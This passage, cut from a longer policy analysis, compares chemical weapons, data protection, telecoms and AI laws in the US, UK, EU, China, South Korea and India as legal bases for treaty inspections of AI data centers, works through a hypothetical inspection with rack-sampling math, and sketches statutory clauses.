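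The law's rules on chemical samples are more useful. The site's owner or operator decides whether the company's staff or the inspectors take a sample, and no sample may leave the United States for analysis. The nearest equivalent in AI is a model checkpoint. Under the same rule, inspectors could test a checkpoint or rerun part of its training in a secure American data center without sending a copy abroad. The draft AI treaty conflicts with this because it obliges states to give checkpoints to the inspectorate on request.

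Section 6727 of the U.S. Code undermines this arrangement by letting the President refuse any facility inspection that may threaten national security interests. If Congress copied this section into an AI law, an American lab with military contracts would be an obvious candidate for refusal. China would then have good reason to reserve the same right, and each side could close the sites the other most wanted to see.

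### A challenge inspection needs evidence of a crime

If a site's owner refuses a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant. The judge must find probable cause, meaning evidence that would lead a sensible person to expect proof of a violation there. The application must also describe in detail the site and the things to be seized.

Hersey and Ventura (1998), in *Challenging Challenge Inspections*, argued that the government would usually fail to get a criminal warrant for a challenge inspection. They were writing about an earlier bill that would have allowed administrative warrants for these inspections, but their analysis of criminal warrants applies to the law that Congress passed. The state demanding an inspection has to explain its suspicion, but it does not have to prove anything, reveal its source (who may well be a spy), or specify which part of a building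 to search. But American judges want to know how an informant learned something and whether the informant is reliable.

They also rejected administrative warrants for challenge inspections, because these warrants depend on a general plan for inspecting similar sites, while a challenge inspection targets one building. A pen factory might use a listed chemical without its owners expecting foreign inspectors to search it for chemical weapons.

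Their conclusion on criminal warrants is somewhat too pessimistic. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), which they rely on to define probable cause, the police began with an anonymous letter and confirmed parts of it themselves. The US government could likewise confirm parts of a foreign accusation, and the law allows it to submit any other evidence of a violation. In an AI case, electricity bills and records of chip purchases might add enough support to a vague accusation to establish probable cause.

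But this solution works only if the government wants the inspection to happen. If it were secretly supporting a banned training run, it would not look for evidence to confirm China's suspicion. It could take the accusation to a judge without supporting evidence, lose, and say the Constitution prevented the inspection.

The Justice Department's *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons* (1996) pointed to a clause in the Chemical Weapons Convention that lets a state take account of its constitutional rules on searches when it grants access. If a judge refused a warrant, the inspection would not go ahead, but the United States would still be complying with the treaty. Rotunda, in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, warned that other countries might then use their own constitutions as an excuse. An AI treaty would probably need a similar constitutional clause before the Senate would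 accept it.

Time would also be a problem. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country to let them into a suspected site, while the draft AI treaty gives it 24 hours. An American prosecutor might assemble evidence of probable cause in four and a half days, but would often struggle to do it in one.

### The constitutional argument of the 1990s

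The Justice Department defended the treaty to the Senate by saying that officials would enter only with consent or a warrant, except in emergencies. It expected most companies to consent because the chemical industry supported the treaty. If a company with a declared site refused, the department argued, an administrative warrant would be justified because sites were selected neutrally. The department also described chemical manufacturing as pervasively regulated, mainly under environmental law.

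Rotunda, a law professor, disputed that description. In a 1986 case about aerial photographs of a Dow Chemical plant, the Supreme Court had recognized that the company could expect privacy inside its buildings. He added that the treaty covered soap makers and private garages, which were not pervasively regulated. These objections to warrantless inspections were serious, but they have much less force against the law Congress passed, which requires a warrant if the owner refuses.

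Rotunda also argued that an easily evaded inspection system is harder to defend in court. In *Chandler v. Miller* (1997) the Supreme Court struck down a Georgia law that required candidates for state office to pass a drug test, partly because they could choose the date and abstain beforehand. He thought the exemption for personal cars had a similar flaw, since a few drops of a nerve agent can kill. An AI inspection that gave a lab a week to prepare its model for a test would be open to the same criticism. The comparison with *Chandler* is weaker where a judge has issued a warrant, because Georgia tested candidates without one.

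Pilon, a constitutional scholar at the libertarian Cato Institute, raised a more fundamental objection. Drawing on the work of John Yoo, a law professor, he argued that the Constitution does not let foreign officials exercise federal power over Americans, because they do not answer to anyone Americans elect. Yoo had suggested solving this by requiring a federal judge's warrant before any search. Pilon replied that this would force a choice between a constitutional treaty and an effective one.

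The 1998 law largely adopts Yoo's remedy and also places an American official, the FBI agent, at the site. Pilon's dilemma seems exaggerated for routine inspections, because a judge who receives a proper affidavit must issue the warrant. Pilon was closer to right about challenge inspections, where the constitutional safeguard could stop the visit.

Commentators also disagreed about what a company could do if an inspection was unlawful. Two supporters of the treaty, Barry Kellman and Edward Tanzman, proposed that Congress bar judges from halting inspections but let companies sue for damages afterward. Hersey and Ventura considered such a ban unconstitutional, and Rotunda objected that damages cannot remedy an illegal search. Congress did not include the ban in the warrant provisions it enacted.

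Rotunda accepted that money could compensate for stolen trade secrets, which count as property under the Constitution, but objected that nobody had set up a way to pay that compensation. Congress responded in the 1998 law by letting companies sue the US government if an international inspector takes their property or causes them other harm. It also prohibited the government from requiring companies to waive their constitutional rights as a condition of receiving federal contracts.

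The right to sue would be especially valuable to an AI lab, which could not expect to collect damages from a foreign inspector who had gone home. The government might also owe compensation for installing equipment. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Supreme Court required payment for a permanent cable television box on a landlord's building, even though the box took up very little space. Compensation for a camera in a server room would presumably be small.

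### How often the government has needed a warrant

The Justice Department's prediction that companies would consent seems to have been right. There appear to be no published court decisions about a warrant under section 6725. This is weak evidence, because owners do not normally take part in the hearing and may never challenge the warrant, but frequent refusals would probably have led to at least one reported dispute. No state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so the criminal warrant has been tested even less.

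The treaty gives chemical companies a commercial reason to cooperate, because it restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that have not joined. An AI lab might have more to lose from an inspection than a chemical company, because its most valuable secret is a file that someone could copy in hours. A rival who learned how a chemical plant worked would still have to build one.

### Britain: a minister's authorization

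Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 admits inspectors much more directly. Under section 25, a minister can sign an authorization for a routine or challenge inspection that describes the area, states the type of inspection and names the members of the team. The inspectors may then exercise all their treaty rights of access within that area, without needing a magistrate's approval or the occupier's consent.

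Officials called the in-country escort accompany the inspectors and can ask the police for help. The police may use reasonable force. The occupier is entitled to see a copy of the authorization, and obstructing the team is a crime punishable by a fine. Separately, section 29 lets magistrates issue search warrants when there are grounds to suspect an offense under the Act.

The UK's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 goes further than the laws that empower the ICO and Ofcom, because it gives foreign inspectors their own right of entry. It also lets inspectors maintain and adjust instruments on the site, and makes it an offense to interfere with equipment they have installed. An AI law could apply the same rules to cameras and seals. Section 32 permits officials to share confidential business information for the purposes of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

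The Act gives inspectors whatever rights the treaty contains, so Parliament did not have to list them, but any vagueness in the treaty carries over into British law. If an AI treaty implemented the same way allowed access to "relevant data" without mentioning model weights, a lab in London could not tell from the statute whether it had to hand them over.

Britain also adopted the restriction on the courts that American critics opposed. Nobody can challenge the validity of an authorization until the inspection is over, and judges cannot hear a case that would delay the inspection. A minister could therefore meet the draft AI treaty's 24-hour deadline without first going to a judge. The company can still go to court afterward, as the European Court of Human Rights would expect, but by then it may be too late to protect its model weights. A British AI law could therefore keep the fast procedure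 for counting chips and reading logs, but require a judge's approval before anyone copies a model.

### Rights of entry in US AI proposals

American AI laws and bills have tended to require documents and tests rather than access to buildings. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, makes large developers publish their safety policies and report serious incidents to the state, but it does not let officials enter a lab.

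The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the same month, would go further. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a federal testing program and, on request, give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights. A developer that did not comply could not release its system and would risk a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The bill contains no right of entry. Under *Patel*, the government would have to let a developer contest a demand before penalizing it.

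In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would place evaluators inside leading labs. The outline itself gives no one a right of entry. If the law forced labs to admit evaluators acting for the government, the Fourth Amendment would apply to the evaluators much as it does to a housing inspector, even if they worked for a private firm.

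Amodei also proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block dangerous training, which could help with that problem. Such rules, unlike an order to admit inspectors, can count as evidence that an industry is closely regulated. After a few years under them, a frontier lab would find it harder to claim that it had never expected to be inspected. A company that only rents out chips could still make that claim, unless Congress regulated it too.

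## China, South Korea and India: entry on an agency's own authority, and a law that restricts it

American officials usually need a judge's warrant if a company refuses to let them in. Chinese and South Korean officials can enter on their own agency's authority, and a court gets involved only if the company sues. India's data protection regulator, by contrast, has no express statutory right to enter a building, and its statute limits what it may do to a company's premises and equipment.

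### China: approval from the head of the agency

China's Personal Information Protection Law has applied since November 2021 to organizations that handle data about identifiable people. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, coordinates enforcement. Under Article 63, regulators can question the people involved, inspect premises, examine equipment, and copy contracts, account books and other records. They can also seal or seize equipment if they have evidence that someone used it to process personal data illegally, but they must first report in writing to the head of their agency and get approval.

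No judge takes part. The company must cooperate and "may not deny or obstruct" the officials, according to the translation on CYRILLA, an online archive of laws on digital rights.

It is less clear whether officials must suspect a violation before they visit. That translation and Prighter's *Departments Performing Personal Information Protection Duties* tie on-site inspection to a suspected violation. But the Chinese text lists on-site inspection and the investigation of suspected violations one after the other, so a regulator could argue that it may also visit a company it does not suspect. A law on routine treaty inspections would have to settle whether suspicion is required.

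Article 63 has no special rule for model weights. If a lab had trained a model on personal data, officials could argue that the weights were relevant material and copy them.

### Suing the agency afterward

A Chinese company that objects to a seizure can ask for administrative reconsideration (a review within the government) or sue the agency under the Administrative Litigation Law. It generally has 60 days to ask for reconsideration and six months to sue. The court can annul the seizure if the agency lacked evidence, broke the required procedure or exceeded its powers. The seizure normally stays in force during either process. A separate law on compulsory measures limits most seizures to 30 days, with one possible extension of up to 30 more.

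The internet regulator has also had detailed procedural rules since June 2023, covering matters such as jurisdiction and evidence (Chen 2025, in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*). A company can therefore point to specific rules if officials break them. It would find it harder to challenge a visit in which officials only looked around.

In practice this review offers companies little protection. The Communist Party's political and legal committees oversee both the courts and the police, and a company that sues its regulator still needs that regulator's goodwill afterward. In July 2021, officials from seven agencies, including the police and the state security ministry, went on site at the ride-hailing company Didi to conduct a cybersecurity review. A year later the internet regulator fined Didi about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion), and the company publicly accepted the decision. The cybersecurity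 review began before Article 63 took effect, but the case shows that even a very large company may expect to gain little from a lawsuit.

### Police visits to data centers

Chinese police have separate inspection powers, which are closer to what an AI treaty needs because they expressly cover data centers. The *Regulations on Internet Security Supervision and Inspection by Public Security Bodies* (2018), translated by DigiChina, allowed teams of at least two officers with a written notice from the local police to enter a company's computer rooms and copy information related to the inspection. Officers also checked whether data centers kept records of the customers who rented their servers. Treaty inspectors would want the same records to find out which lab was using a rented cluster.

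New measures replaced these rules on 1 October 2026. They cover companies that process data as well as those that run networks, according to Xinhua's *公安部发布《公安机关网络空间安全监督检查办法》* (2026). MLex's *China expands police cybersecurity inspections of data, algorithms under new rules* (2026) reports that the measures also bring algorithms more explicitly into police inspections.

Under the draft that the Ministry of Public Security published for comment, *公安机关网络空间安全监督检查办法（征求意见稿）*, police officers could enter machine rooms, question managers, copy information and carry out penetration tests, which are simulated attacks on a company's systems. Every year they would visit operators of critical infrastructure and of networks at level three or above in China's five-level security scheme, whether or not they suspected anyone of wrongdoing.

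A yearly machine-room visit that requires no suspicion of wrongdoing is very close to a routine inspection under a treaty. But the purpose of the police visit is to check whether companies protect their networks and data and keep the required records. An officer could copy a log to look for an intrusion, but would have no evident reason to add up the computation that went into a model.

China has also tried to limit the burden on companies. Xinhua reports that the final measures require police to notify the internet regulator and the industry's regulator before inspecting on site, and to inspect jointly where possible. Only police at prefecture level or higher may organize remote penetration tests.

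### South Korea: entry after a complaint

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, gives the Ministry of Science and ICT a right of entry written specifically for AI companies. Under Article 40, on "fact-finding investigations", the ministry can investigate if it finds or suspects a breach of certain duties, or receives a report or complaint about one. Its officials may enter the company's offices and examine ledgers and documents.

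Asia Economy, a South Korean newspaper, reported that the ministry added Article 40 to the bill in November 2024, on the day a parliamentary subcommittee met to approve it. Officials told lawmakers they needed the article to deal with problems such as deepfake crimes, and it passed without much discussion.

AI companies later objected to the fact-finding investigation clause in South Korea's AI Basic Act. A complaint can be enough to start an investigation, so a small company might face one over something as minor as a missing label on an AI-made image. Asia Economy's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* describes the clause as one of the most controversial in the Act. In September 2025, the government responded with a plan to let officials skip an investigation if they already had enough evidence or if the complaint was unjustified, according to Asia Economy's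 *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*.

South Korea's general law on administrative investigations normally requires officials to give written notice seven days before a visit, but they can arrive without notice if a warning might lead someone to destroy evidence.

After an investigation, the minister can order a company to stop or correct a breach, as DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* explains. A company that breaches the rules on high-impact AI (AI in sensitive areas such as healthcare and hiring) risks a fine of at most 30 million won (about $20,000), and only if it ignores such an order, according to Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026). The Act does not appear to set a fine for refusing entry, so a leading lab with something to hide could keep officials out with little penalty.

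The ministry is also deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life or human rights violations, according to the US Commerce Department's International Trade Administration. There are no public reports of officials entering an AI company under Article 40.

Two other features of the Act would limit its use for a treaty. Its safety duties for advanced models start at 10²⁶ training operations, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). That threshold is 100 times the level at which the draft treaty would ban training altogether. The Act also applies to foreign companies whose AI affects South Korean users, and the largest must appoint a local representative. The ministry can send questions to that representative, but the servers remain abroad.

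### South Korea's data protection commission and DeepSeek

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission can enter a company's premises on its own authority. It can demand documents from a company it suspects of a breach. If the company does not supply them, or the commission finds a breach, it can send officials to inspect the company's premises and records. Since September 2023 it has also been able to carry out preventive checks on companies whose handling of data seems risky, even if it does not suspect a breach.

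The commission carried out a preventive check on DeepSeek in early 2025, during which DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its chatbot app in South Korea. In April the commission announced that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including the text they typed into the chatbot, to firms in China and the United States without the users' consent. DeepSeek resumed downloads a few days later.

The commission obtained these results without entering a data center, because officials can observe from outside where an app sends its data, but they could not discover a training run this way.

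### India: a regulator that may not disrupt business

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 provides for a Data Protection Board to investigate breaches and impose penalties. Section 28, as published on India Code, the government's database of statutes, gives the Board some of the powers of a civil court. The Board can summon people and question them under oath, order them to produce documents, and inspect data and account books. Police officers must help if the Board asks. Section 28 does not mention entering premises, and the Board is meant to work as far as possible as a "digital office", with complaints and hearings online.

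The same section forbids the Board to "prevent access to any premises" or take equipment if this may harm a company's day-to-day functioning. The condition about harm could be read as applying only to taking equipment, in which case the Board could never close a building to the people who work there.

At an AI company, this rule would stop officials from removing servers answering customers' questions. It would offer less protection to a spare drive holding an old checkpoint, or to one of thousands of chips, taken for testing. But section 28 does not clearly let the Board take those either. The rule would also conflict with the draft treaty's requirement to switch off chips that inspectors cannot check, so Indian legislators would have to make an exception.

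Routine visits would need a new law too. The Board can open an inquiry only after a complaint, a data breach report, a government referral or a court direction, and it must record why the grounds are sufficient. The central government can exempt state agencies from the Act on security grounds. For the Act's first five years, it can also exempt any company from any provision for a period it sets. If a treaty law copied these exemptions, the government could exempt the labs it most wanted to protect.

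A company has 60 days to appeal the Board's orders to a tribunal, which should try to decide the appeal within six months. The Act bars civil courts from hearing these disputes and from halting the Board's actions with an injunction. India's High Courts keep their constitutional power to review what officials do.

None of this has been tested in practice. The Act is only partly in force, according to CMS INDUSLAW's *FAQs on the Digital Personal Data Protection Act and Rules*. Section 28 takes effect in May 2027 under the timetable the government set in November 2025.

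### India: searches for illegal telecoms equipment

Four months after passing the data protection law, India's Parliament gave telecoms officials far stronger powers. Under section 43 of the Telecommunications Act 2023 (also on India Code), an officer authorized by the central government may search any building, vehicle, ship or aircraft. The officer needs only "reason to believe" that someone keeps or hides unauthorized telecoms or radio equipment there in connection with an offense under the Act. The officer may then seize the equipment. One such offense is running a network without authorization, punishable by up to three years in prison.

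Section 43 does not mention a warrant, advance notice or harm to the owner's business. Indian courts can still examine afterward whether the officer had relevant grounds for the belief. Khaitan & Co's *Government Enacts Selected Provisions of the Telecommunications Act, 2023* (2024) reports that the government brought the first parts of the Act, including section 43, into force on 26 June 2024.

India's government can also take temporary possession of an entire telecoms network in a public emergency, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Legislative Brief Telecommunications Bill 2023*.

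The difference between the two Indian laws makes sense because the Data Protection Board will mostly deal with companies that process data lawfully and need their computers every day, while telecoms officers search for illegal equipment. An AI law could make the same distinction, with inspectors avoiding disruption at declared sites and officers seizing chips from hidden clusters. But Section 43 would be a risky model for those searches because it sets no rules on what officers may do with data stored on the equipment they seize.

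### Is a signature equal to a warrant?

If an AI treaty sent inspectors to both China and the United States, a Chinese official could authorize entry to a private data center by signing an approval, while an American official might first have to persuade a judge. Each government could plausibly complain that the arrangement favored the other.

There is a good argument that access would still be equal. A treaty obliges each state to let inspectors in on time and usually lets it choose the domestic procedure. Under international law, a country normally cannot use its own laws as an excuse for breaking a treaty, so the United States would be responsible for any delay in its courts. For routine visits, the delay should be short if Congress copied the warrant procedure from its chemical weapons law. The Chemical Weapons Convention already works with a minister's signature in Britain and a judge's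 warrant in the United States.

The argument is weaker for challenge inspections, because a judge can refuse them. If China requested 20 a year, the maximum under the draft treaty, and American judges refused a quarter of the warrants, China would lose five inspections. The United States would lose none if Chinese officials approved every US request. This could happen even if both governments acted in good faith, and under a constitutional clause like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, the lost inspections would not count as violations.

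China might then restrict access in return. Article 43 of its data protection law already allows measures against a country that discriminates against China over personal data. Creemers and Webster (2021), in *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*, first translated the word for these measures as "retaliatory" and later changed it to "reciprocal".

But an official whose signature allows entry to any building can also refuse to sign, and a Chinese court is very unlikely to overrule a refusal that the leadership wants. This matters most if the government itself is behind a banned training run. The American government could also deliberately present a judge with a weak case, but its application would leave a record that Congress might later examine.

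Comparing what inspectors obtain would be fairer than comparing how they get in. The treaty could require a record of how many hours they waited, which rooms and logs they saw, and how many visits failed. It could also attach the same consequence to every failed visit, whether the cause was a judge or an unsigned form. The draft treaty's rule on switching off chips could provide that consequence.

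American companies would probably challenge such a rule. They could cite *Camara* to argue that switching off their chips punished them for insisting on a warrant. The government would have a better case if it had made verified operation a condition of the cluster's permit from the start.

### Access for foreign inspectors

A country that gives its own officials easy access may still keep foreigners out. South Korea's Article 40 allows the ministry's officials to visit, and India's section 43 allows officers authorized by the central government to conduct searches. The Chinese consultation draft would let police hire outside technical specialists, but those who take part in penetration tests would have to pass background checks and work under security controls throughout.

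The Chinese draft also forbids police from using what they learn for anything except cyberspace security and from giving it to other organizations or individuals. An officer could therefore copy a data center's logs but not send them to an inspectorate. China's Data Security Law prohibits companies from giving data stored in the country to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without government approval. A law implementing a treaty would need a provision allowing disclosure despite both rules.

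China has shown that it can make such arrangements by admitting international chemical weapons inspectors since 1997. The inspectors enter under rights and immunities that the Chemical Weapons Convention gives them, and do not rely on Chinese police powers.

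## One treaty inspection tested against each law

Unlike the chemical weapons laws, data protection and telecoms laws make no special arrangements for international inspectors. Testing one hypothetical inspection against both kinds of law shows which steps would fail and what legislators would have to add.

The table applies the eight questions to five laws. It assumes a routine visit, when nobody suspects a breach.

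| | UK data protection | Ofcom, online safety | Ofcom, telecoms security | EU AI Office | US chemical weapons law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What triggers entry? | The regulator's decision | The regulator's decision | The regulator's decision | A decision that the visit is necessary | Selection by the treaty body, at random for some sites |
| 2. Shortest notice | 7 days | 7 days | 14 days, and an appeal suspends entry | None | No fixed minimum |
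| 3. Which premises? | Those named in a notice to a controller or processor | Those used to provide a regulated service | Those named in a notice to a public telecoms provider | An AI operator's business premises in the Union | Declared sites |
| 4. Running systems | Observe; operate and test only with a warrant | Observe; see a test ordered 7 days ahead | Observe; order tests | Order access | Inspect processes and controls |
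| 5. Copy or take | Copies; seizure only with a warrant | Copies; seizure only with a warrant | Copies | Copies | Items named in the warrant; samples stay in the US |
| 6. What does the court decide? | Whether the company disobeyed a notice | Whether there are grounds for suspicion | Appeals; no warrants | National judge checks the use of force; EU Court reviews the rest | Whether the government's affidavit is complete |
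| 7. Who may enter? | The regulator's members and staff | Anyone Ofcom authorizes | Anyone Ofcom authorizes | AI Office officials | Named foreign inspectors with US escorts |
| 8. Which sites are exempt? | Security bodies; some academic and journalistic work | Homes | Homes | AI used only for military or security purposes | Any site the President closes on security grounds |

### The imagined inspection

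A cloud company owns a 100-megawatt data center with 60,000 AI chips in 833 racks, about 72 per rack. A foreign AI lab rents the whole site and controls the jobs run there from its home country. The host state has declared the site under an AI treaty.

At 9 a.m. on a Monday, the inspectorate tells the host state's national authority that a team will arrive at 9 a.m. on Thursday, 72 hours later. The inspectors want to:

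- open randomly chosen racks and check the chips
- read the job logs
- rerun part of a training job
- question engineers
- take one chip away for examination

The cloud company owns the chips, so it can open the racks and hand one over. Only the lab can supply the logs and training code and make most of the engineers available. A law that binds just one of the two companies would give the inspectors only part of what they need.

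### How much the inspectors would have to check

Suppose the cloud company has filled eight racks with dummy chips and moved the 576 real ones, less than 1 percent of the total, to a hidden site. By the calculation that Scher and colleagues use for H100s, 576 chips of even that speed could finish a training run of the banned size in about 20 days.

The inspectors draw rack numbers at random. If they open n racks, the chance of missing all eight altered ones is:

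(833 − n)/833 × (832 − n)/832 × … × (826 − n)/826

With n = 260 this comes to 4.9 percent, so the inspectors have about a 95 percent chance of opening at least one altered rack. With n = 259 the chance is just under 95 percent.

The number of racks inspectors must open depends heavily on how many the company has altered. If 42 are altered, opening 56 gives the same chance of detection. If only one is altered, inspectors must open 792, which is nearly all of them. Legislators could decide how many racks to let inspectors open only after the treaty stated the smallest diversion that inspectors should be able to find.

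The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognize every altered rack they open. If they recognize only half, opening 260 racks gives a 74 percent chance of finding one. Convincing dummies would therefore help a cheat more than a slightly smaller sample would.

Inspectors could open 260 racks in a day. If two people need ten minutes for each rack, nine pairs would finish in about five hours. The ICO used a team of that size in 2018, when eighteen officers searched Cambridge Analytica's offices for nearly seven hours, according to a Guardian article archived by News Sniffer. If each opened rack is out of use for an hour, the lab loses about 1.3 percent of one day's computing.

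Rerunning the training job takes longer. If the job used 100 racks and the work divides evenly, a single rack needs about 100 minutes to repeat one minute of it, so repeating ten randomly chosen minutes would take about 17 hours. A match would be good evidence but not proof. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool a partial rerun as one of the problems researchers still have to solve.

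### Could a warrant describe so broad a search?

An occupier can normally see from the warrant where officials will look, but in this inspection nobody knows which 260 racks the inspectors will open until they hold the draw.

This would hardly matter in Britain, because *Data Protection Act 2018, Schedule 15* (2018) does not require the judge to list the machines that officials may test.

American judges need more detail. Govinfo's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* requires the affidavit for a routine chemical weapons inspection to state the "items, documents, and areas to be searched and seized". An affidavit for an AI inspection could list all the halls, "up to 260 racks drawn by lot" and "one chip from a rack so drawn". The owner would know the limits of the search beforehand, but not which racks would be drawn.

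A court would probably accept that, because a lottery removes the discretion that worried the Supreme Court in *Camara*. Congress has also accepted a weighted draw for some chemical plants. The treaty body's software weights the draw by the geographical spread of inspections and what the body knows about each site.

The owner could object that the software picks the plant before the judge signs the warrant, while the inspectors draw the racks afterward. The inspectors could answer by drawing the racks early and giving the judge a sealed list. But the government's lawyers would handle the list before the visit, and a government that was helping the lab cheat could pass it to the lab. It would be safer for the judge to approve the method and for the inspectors to hold the draw at the site. They could record the result on the warrant and return it to the court, as ICO officials must already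 do with a statement of the powers they have used.

A challenge inspection would be harder to fit into this form, because a criminal warrant has to be more specific. If the evidence suggests that dummy chips are somewhere in the building, a judge could reasonably authorize a search of every rack. A random sample would then add nothing to the legal case, although inspectors might still use one to save time.

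### In Britain

Parliament would first have to let the ICO inspect for treaty purposes. If it changed nothing else, the notice period would still block the visit, because the quickest assessment notice under *Data Protection Act 2018, Section 146* (2018) that does not require suspicion gives the company seven days' notice.

ICO staff could enter the following Monday. The notice could specify any rack whose number is drawn at random that morning, so that the cloud company could not choose what the staff saw. They could examine the racks but not remove a chip, because an assessment notice does not allow seizure.

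Section 119 of the same Act, part of *The Information Commissioner* (2018), would, as written, support the inspection better. It covers inspections that an international obligation requires and sets no minimum notice period, so 72 hours' notice would be enough. It also makes it an offense to refuse, without a reasonable excuse, any help that the inspecting official reasonably requires. But it doesn't expressly give anyone a right to enter, so the cloud company could block the visit by refusing entry.

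Under the Online Safety Act, the visit would stop earlier because training a model is not a regulated service. If the racks also ran a chatbot that searches the web, Ofcom might be able to enter after seven days. Its officials could then inspect any equipment they found, which suits a random draw.

The rerun would still fail. *OFCOM's powers of entry, inspection and audit* provides for Ofcom to order the occupier of the premises to run a test. The occupier is probably the cloud company, which has neither the lab's code nor its data. Officials can question anyone on the premises, but the engineers who designed the training job are abroad.

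The telecoms security powers would not allow this inspection, because they cover only public telecoms providers. If Parliament extended them to data centers, inspectors would have to wait at least 14 days to enter, and an appeal would extend the wait. The power to order outside tests in *Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, Section 6* (2021) would still help with the rerun, because an independent firm could do the work.

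Britain's Chemical Weapons Act shows that all of these delays can be avoided. If Parliament rewrote the Act for AI, a minister could sign an authorization on Monday and inspectors could enter on Thursday morning.

### In the EU

If the data center were in Finland, the AI Office could arrive within 72 hours, since Article 75a sets no minimum notice. But its officials probably could not enter, because they may enter only the premises of an "operator", and a company that only rents out chips is not one.

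The lab may well be an operator, for example if it offers a chatbot in the EU. The AI Office could then argue that the data center is the lab's business premises. That argument is fairly strong if the lab has leased the building, but much weaker if it only buys computing by the hour.

Once inside, the officials could copy the logs and question staff, but they could not take the chip, because the article mentions only copies and extracts. The AI Office also could not report the findings to a treaty inspectorate.

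### In the United States

If the US law covered AI chips instead of chemicals, it would help the inspectors more than the other laws would. After the six hours allowed for notifying the companies, 66 hours would remain to obtain consent or a warrant.

The first difficulty is whose consent counts. The government may ask the owner "or the operator, occupant, or agent in charge". The cloud company might agree in order to stay on good terms with the government, while the lab objects. In *Chapman v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court ruled that a landlord could not consent to a police search of a tenant's house. The lab could argue by analogy that the cloud company had no right to consent to a search of the lab's files. The government would be safer asking both companies and applying for a warrant if either refused.

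The inspectors could then open the racks and take a chip, although they would have to analyze it in the United States. They could not inspect the logs, because an inspection extends to "all things within the premises" and this lab keeps its logs in another country. The law's exclusion for research data would cause a second dispute, over the training code.

The US law recognizes facility agreements, which can settle such problems in advance by setting the terms of inspection for one site. An agreement for this data center could specify how staff switch off a rack, which racks the inspectors may use for the rerun and where the lab keeps a copy of its logs.

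### Is 72 hours too short or too long?

72 hours is too short for British regulators. Their quickest notice that doesn't require suspicion takes more than twice as long, and an ordinary assessment notice takes at least nine times as long.

In 2018 the ICO took 16 days to get into Cambridge Analytica, more than five times the treaty's notice period. According to *ICO seeks warrant to access Cambridge Analytica systems* (2018), it sought a warrant because the company had missed its deadline. A national authority under a treaty would not have time to wait for a missed deadline before going to court. It should ask for consent on Monday and apply for a warrant the same day if either company hesitates.

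However, 72 hours may be long enough for a company to conceal cheating, because a few trucks can carry eight racks. A company that had hidden 576 chips could bring them back by Wednesday night, pass the inspection and remove them again on Friday. Inspectors would then open 260 racks and find nothing wrong. Cameras at the loading doors, or power readings from the previous weeks, would be better evidence than the count.

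The law should therefore ban anyone from moving chips in or out of the site, or deleting logs, from the moment the notice arrives. The ban should also cover people with innocent reasons to handle the evidence. In 2018, for example, Stroz Friedberg, the consultants Facebook had hired to audit Cambridge Analytica, stood down only when the ICO asked them to.

### The clauses a treaty law would need

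The failures above suggest nine clauses. The wording is only a sketch, and some of it adapts provisions that already exist.

The first clause gives the inspection a lawful purpose and confines it to that purpose:

> The national authority and the inspectors may use the powers in this Act only to check compliance with the treaty. Nobody may use what they find to enforce another law, unless a person's life is in danger.

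The second sentence would frustrate officials who come across smuggled chips or a serious privacy breach. Without it, though, every lab would treat a treaty inspection as a search by all the government's regulators at once.

The trigger must not depend on suspicion, and it must leave officials little choice:

> The inspectors may visit any declared site that the inspectorate has selected by its published random method. They do not need to suspect a breach. They must choose racks, logs and periods of computing by the same method.

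The published method could make larger sites more likely to be selected. It should also give every site some chance, or companies would put banned work in small sites.

Next, the foreign inspectors need powers of their own:

> The authorization must name each inspector. A named inspector may use every power in this Act while an official of the national authority is present.

This follows Ofcom's rule for outsiders who accompany its officials on a search with a warrant. The inspectors would have to stop if the official left the building, so the national authority should send at least one official for each group that works separately. Nine pairs of inspectors would need nine officials, unless some pairs worked within sight of the same official.

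The duties of the cloud company and the lab have to match what each controls:

> The owner must open buildings, racks and equipment. The tenant must provide logs, code and explanations, and make available the engineers the inspectors name. Neither may use a contract with the other as a reason to refuse.

Both companies should receive the notice. UK data protection law offers a partial model. When the ICO serves an assessment notice on a processor, it must, where practicable, send a copy to the controllers whose data the processor handles. A foreign lab should also have to appoint a representative in the host country, because a court cannot easily punish a company that has no staff or property there. The lab's engineers could answer questions by video if they can't travel within 72 hours, although an inspector could not tell who else was in the room.

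A separate clause would cover logs that the lab keeps elsewhere:

> The tenant must keep a complete and readable copy of its job logs at the declared site.

A British-style power to demand files accessible from the premises would not help if nobody at the data center had a password for the lab's system. Requiring a local copy also avoids a dispute over whether one country's officials may demand files stored in another.

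For the rerun and the chip, the law has to allow more than viewing:

> The inspectors may require the tenant to rerun any recorded part of a job on racks the inspectors choose. Code, data and model weights must stay at the site. The inspectors may take one chip, with any board it is fixed to, and must give a receipt. The state must pay for what they take.

Taking a chip threatens the lab less than copying a file would, because a chip's main memory loses its contents without power. The ban on removing weights conflicts with the draft treaty's rule on checkpoints, so the negotiators would have to choose between them.

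The findings then have to reach the inspectorate:

> An official or inspector may give the inspectorate any finding relevant to the treaty, despite any other duty of confidentiality. The inspectorate may not pass on trade secrets that it does not need to establish compliance.

A national law can allow a country's own officials to speak, but it cannot control what a foreign government does with information it already has. The second sentence would therefore work only if the treaty contained the same rule and a penalty for breaking it.

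Military and government sites need a rule that protects secrets without exempting the whole building:

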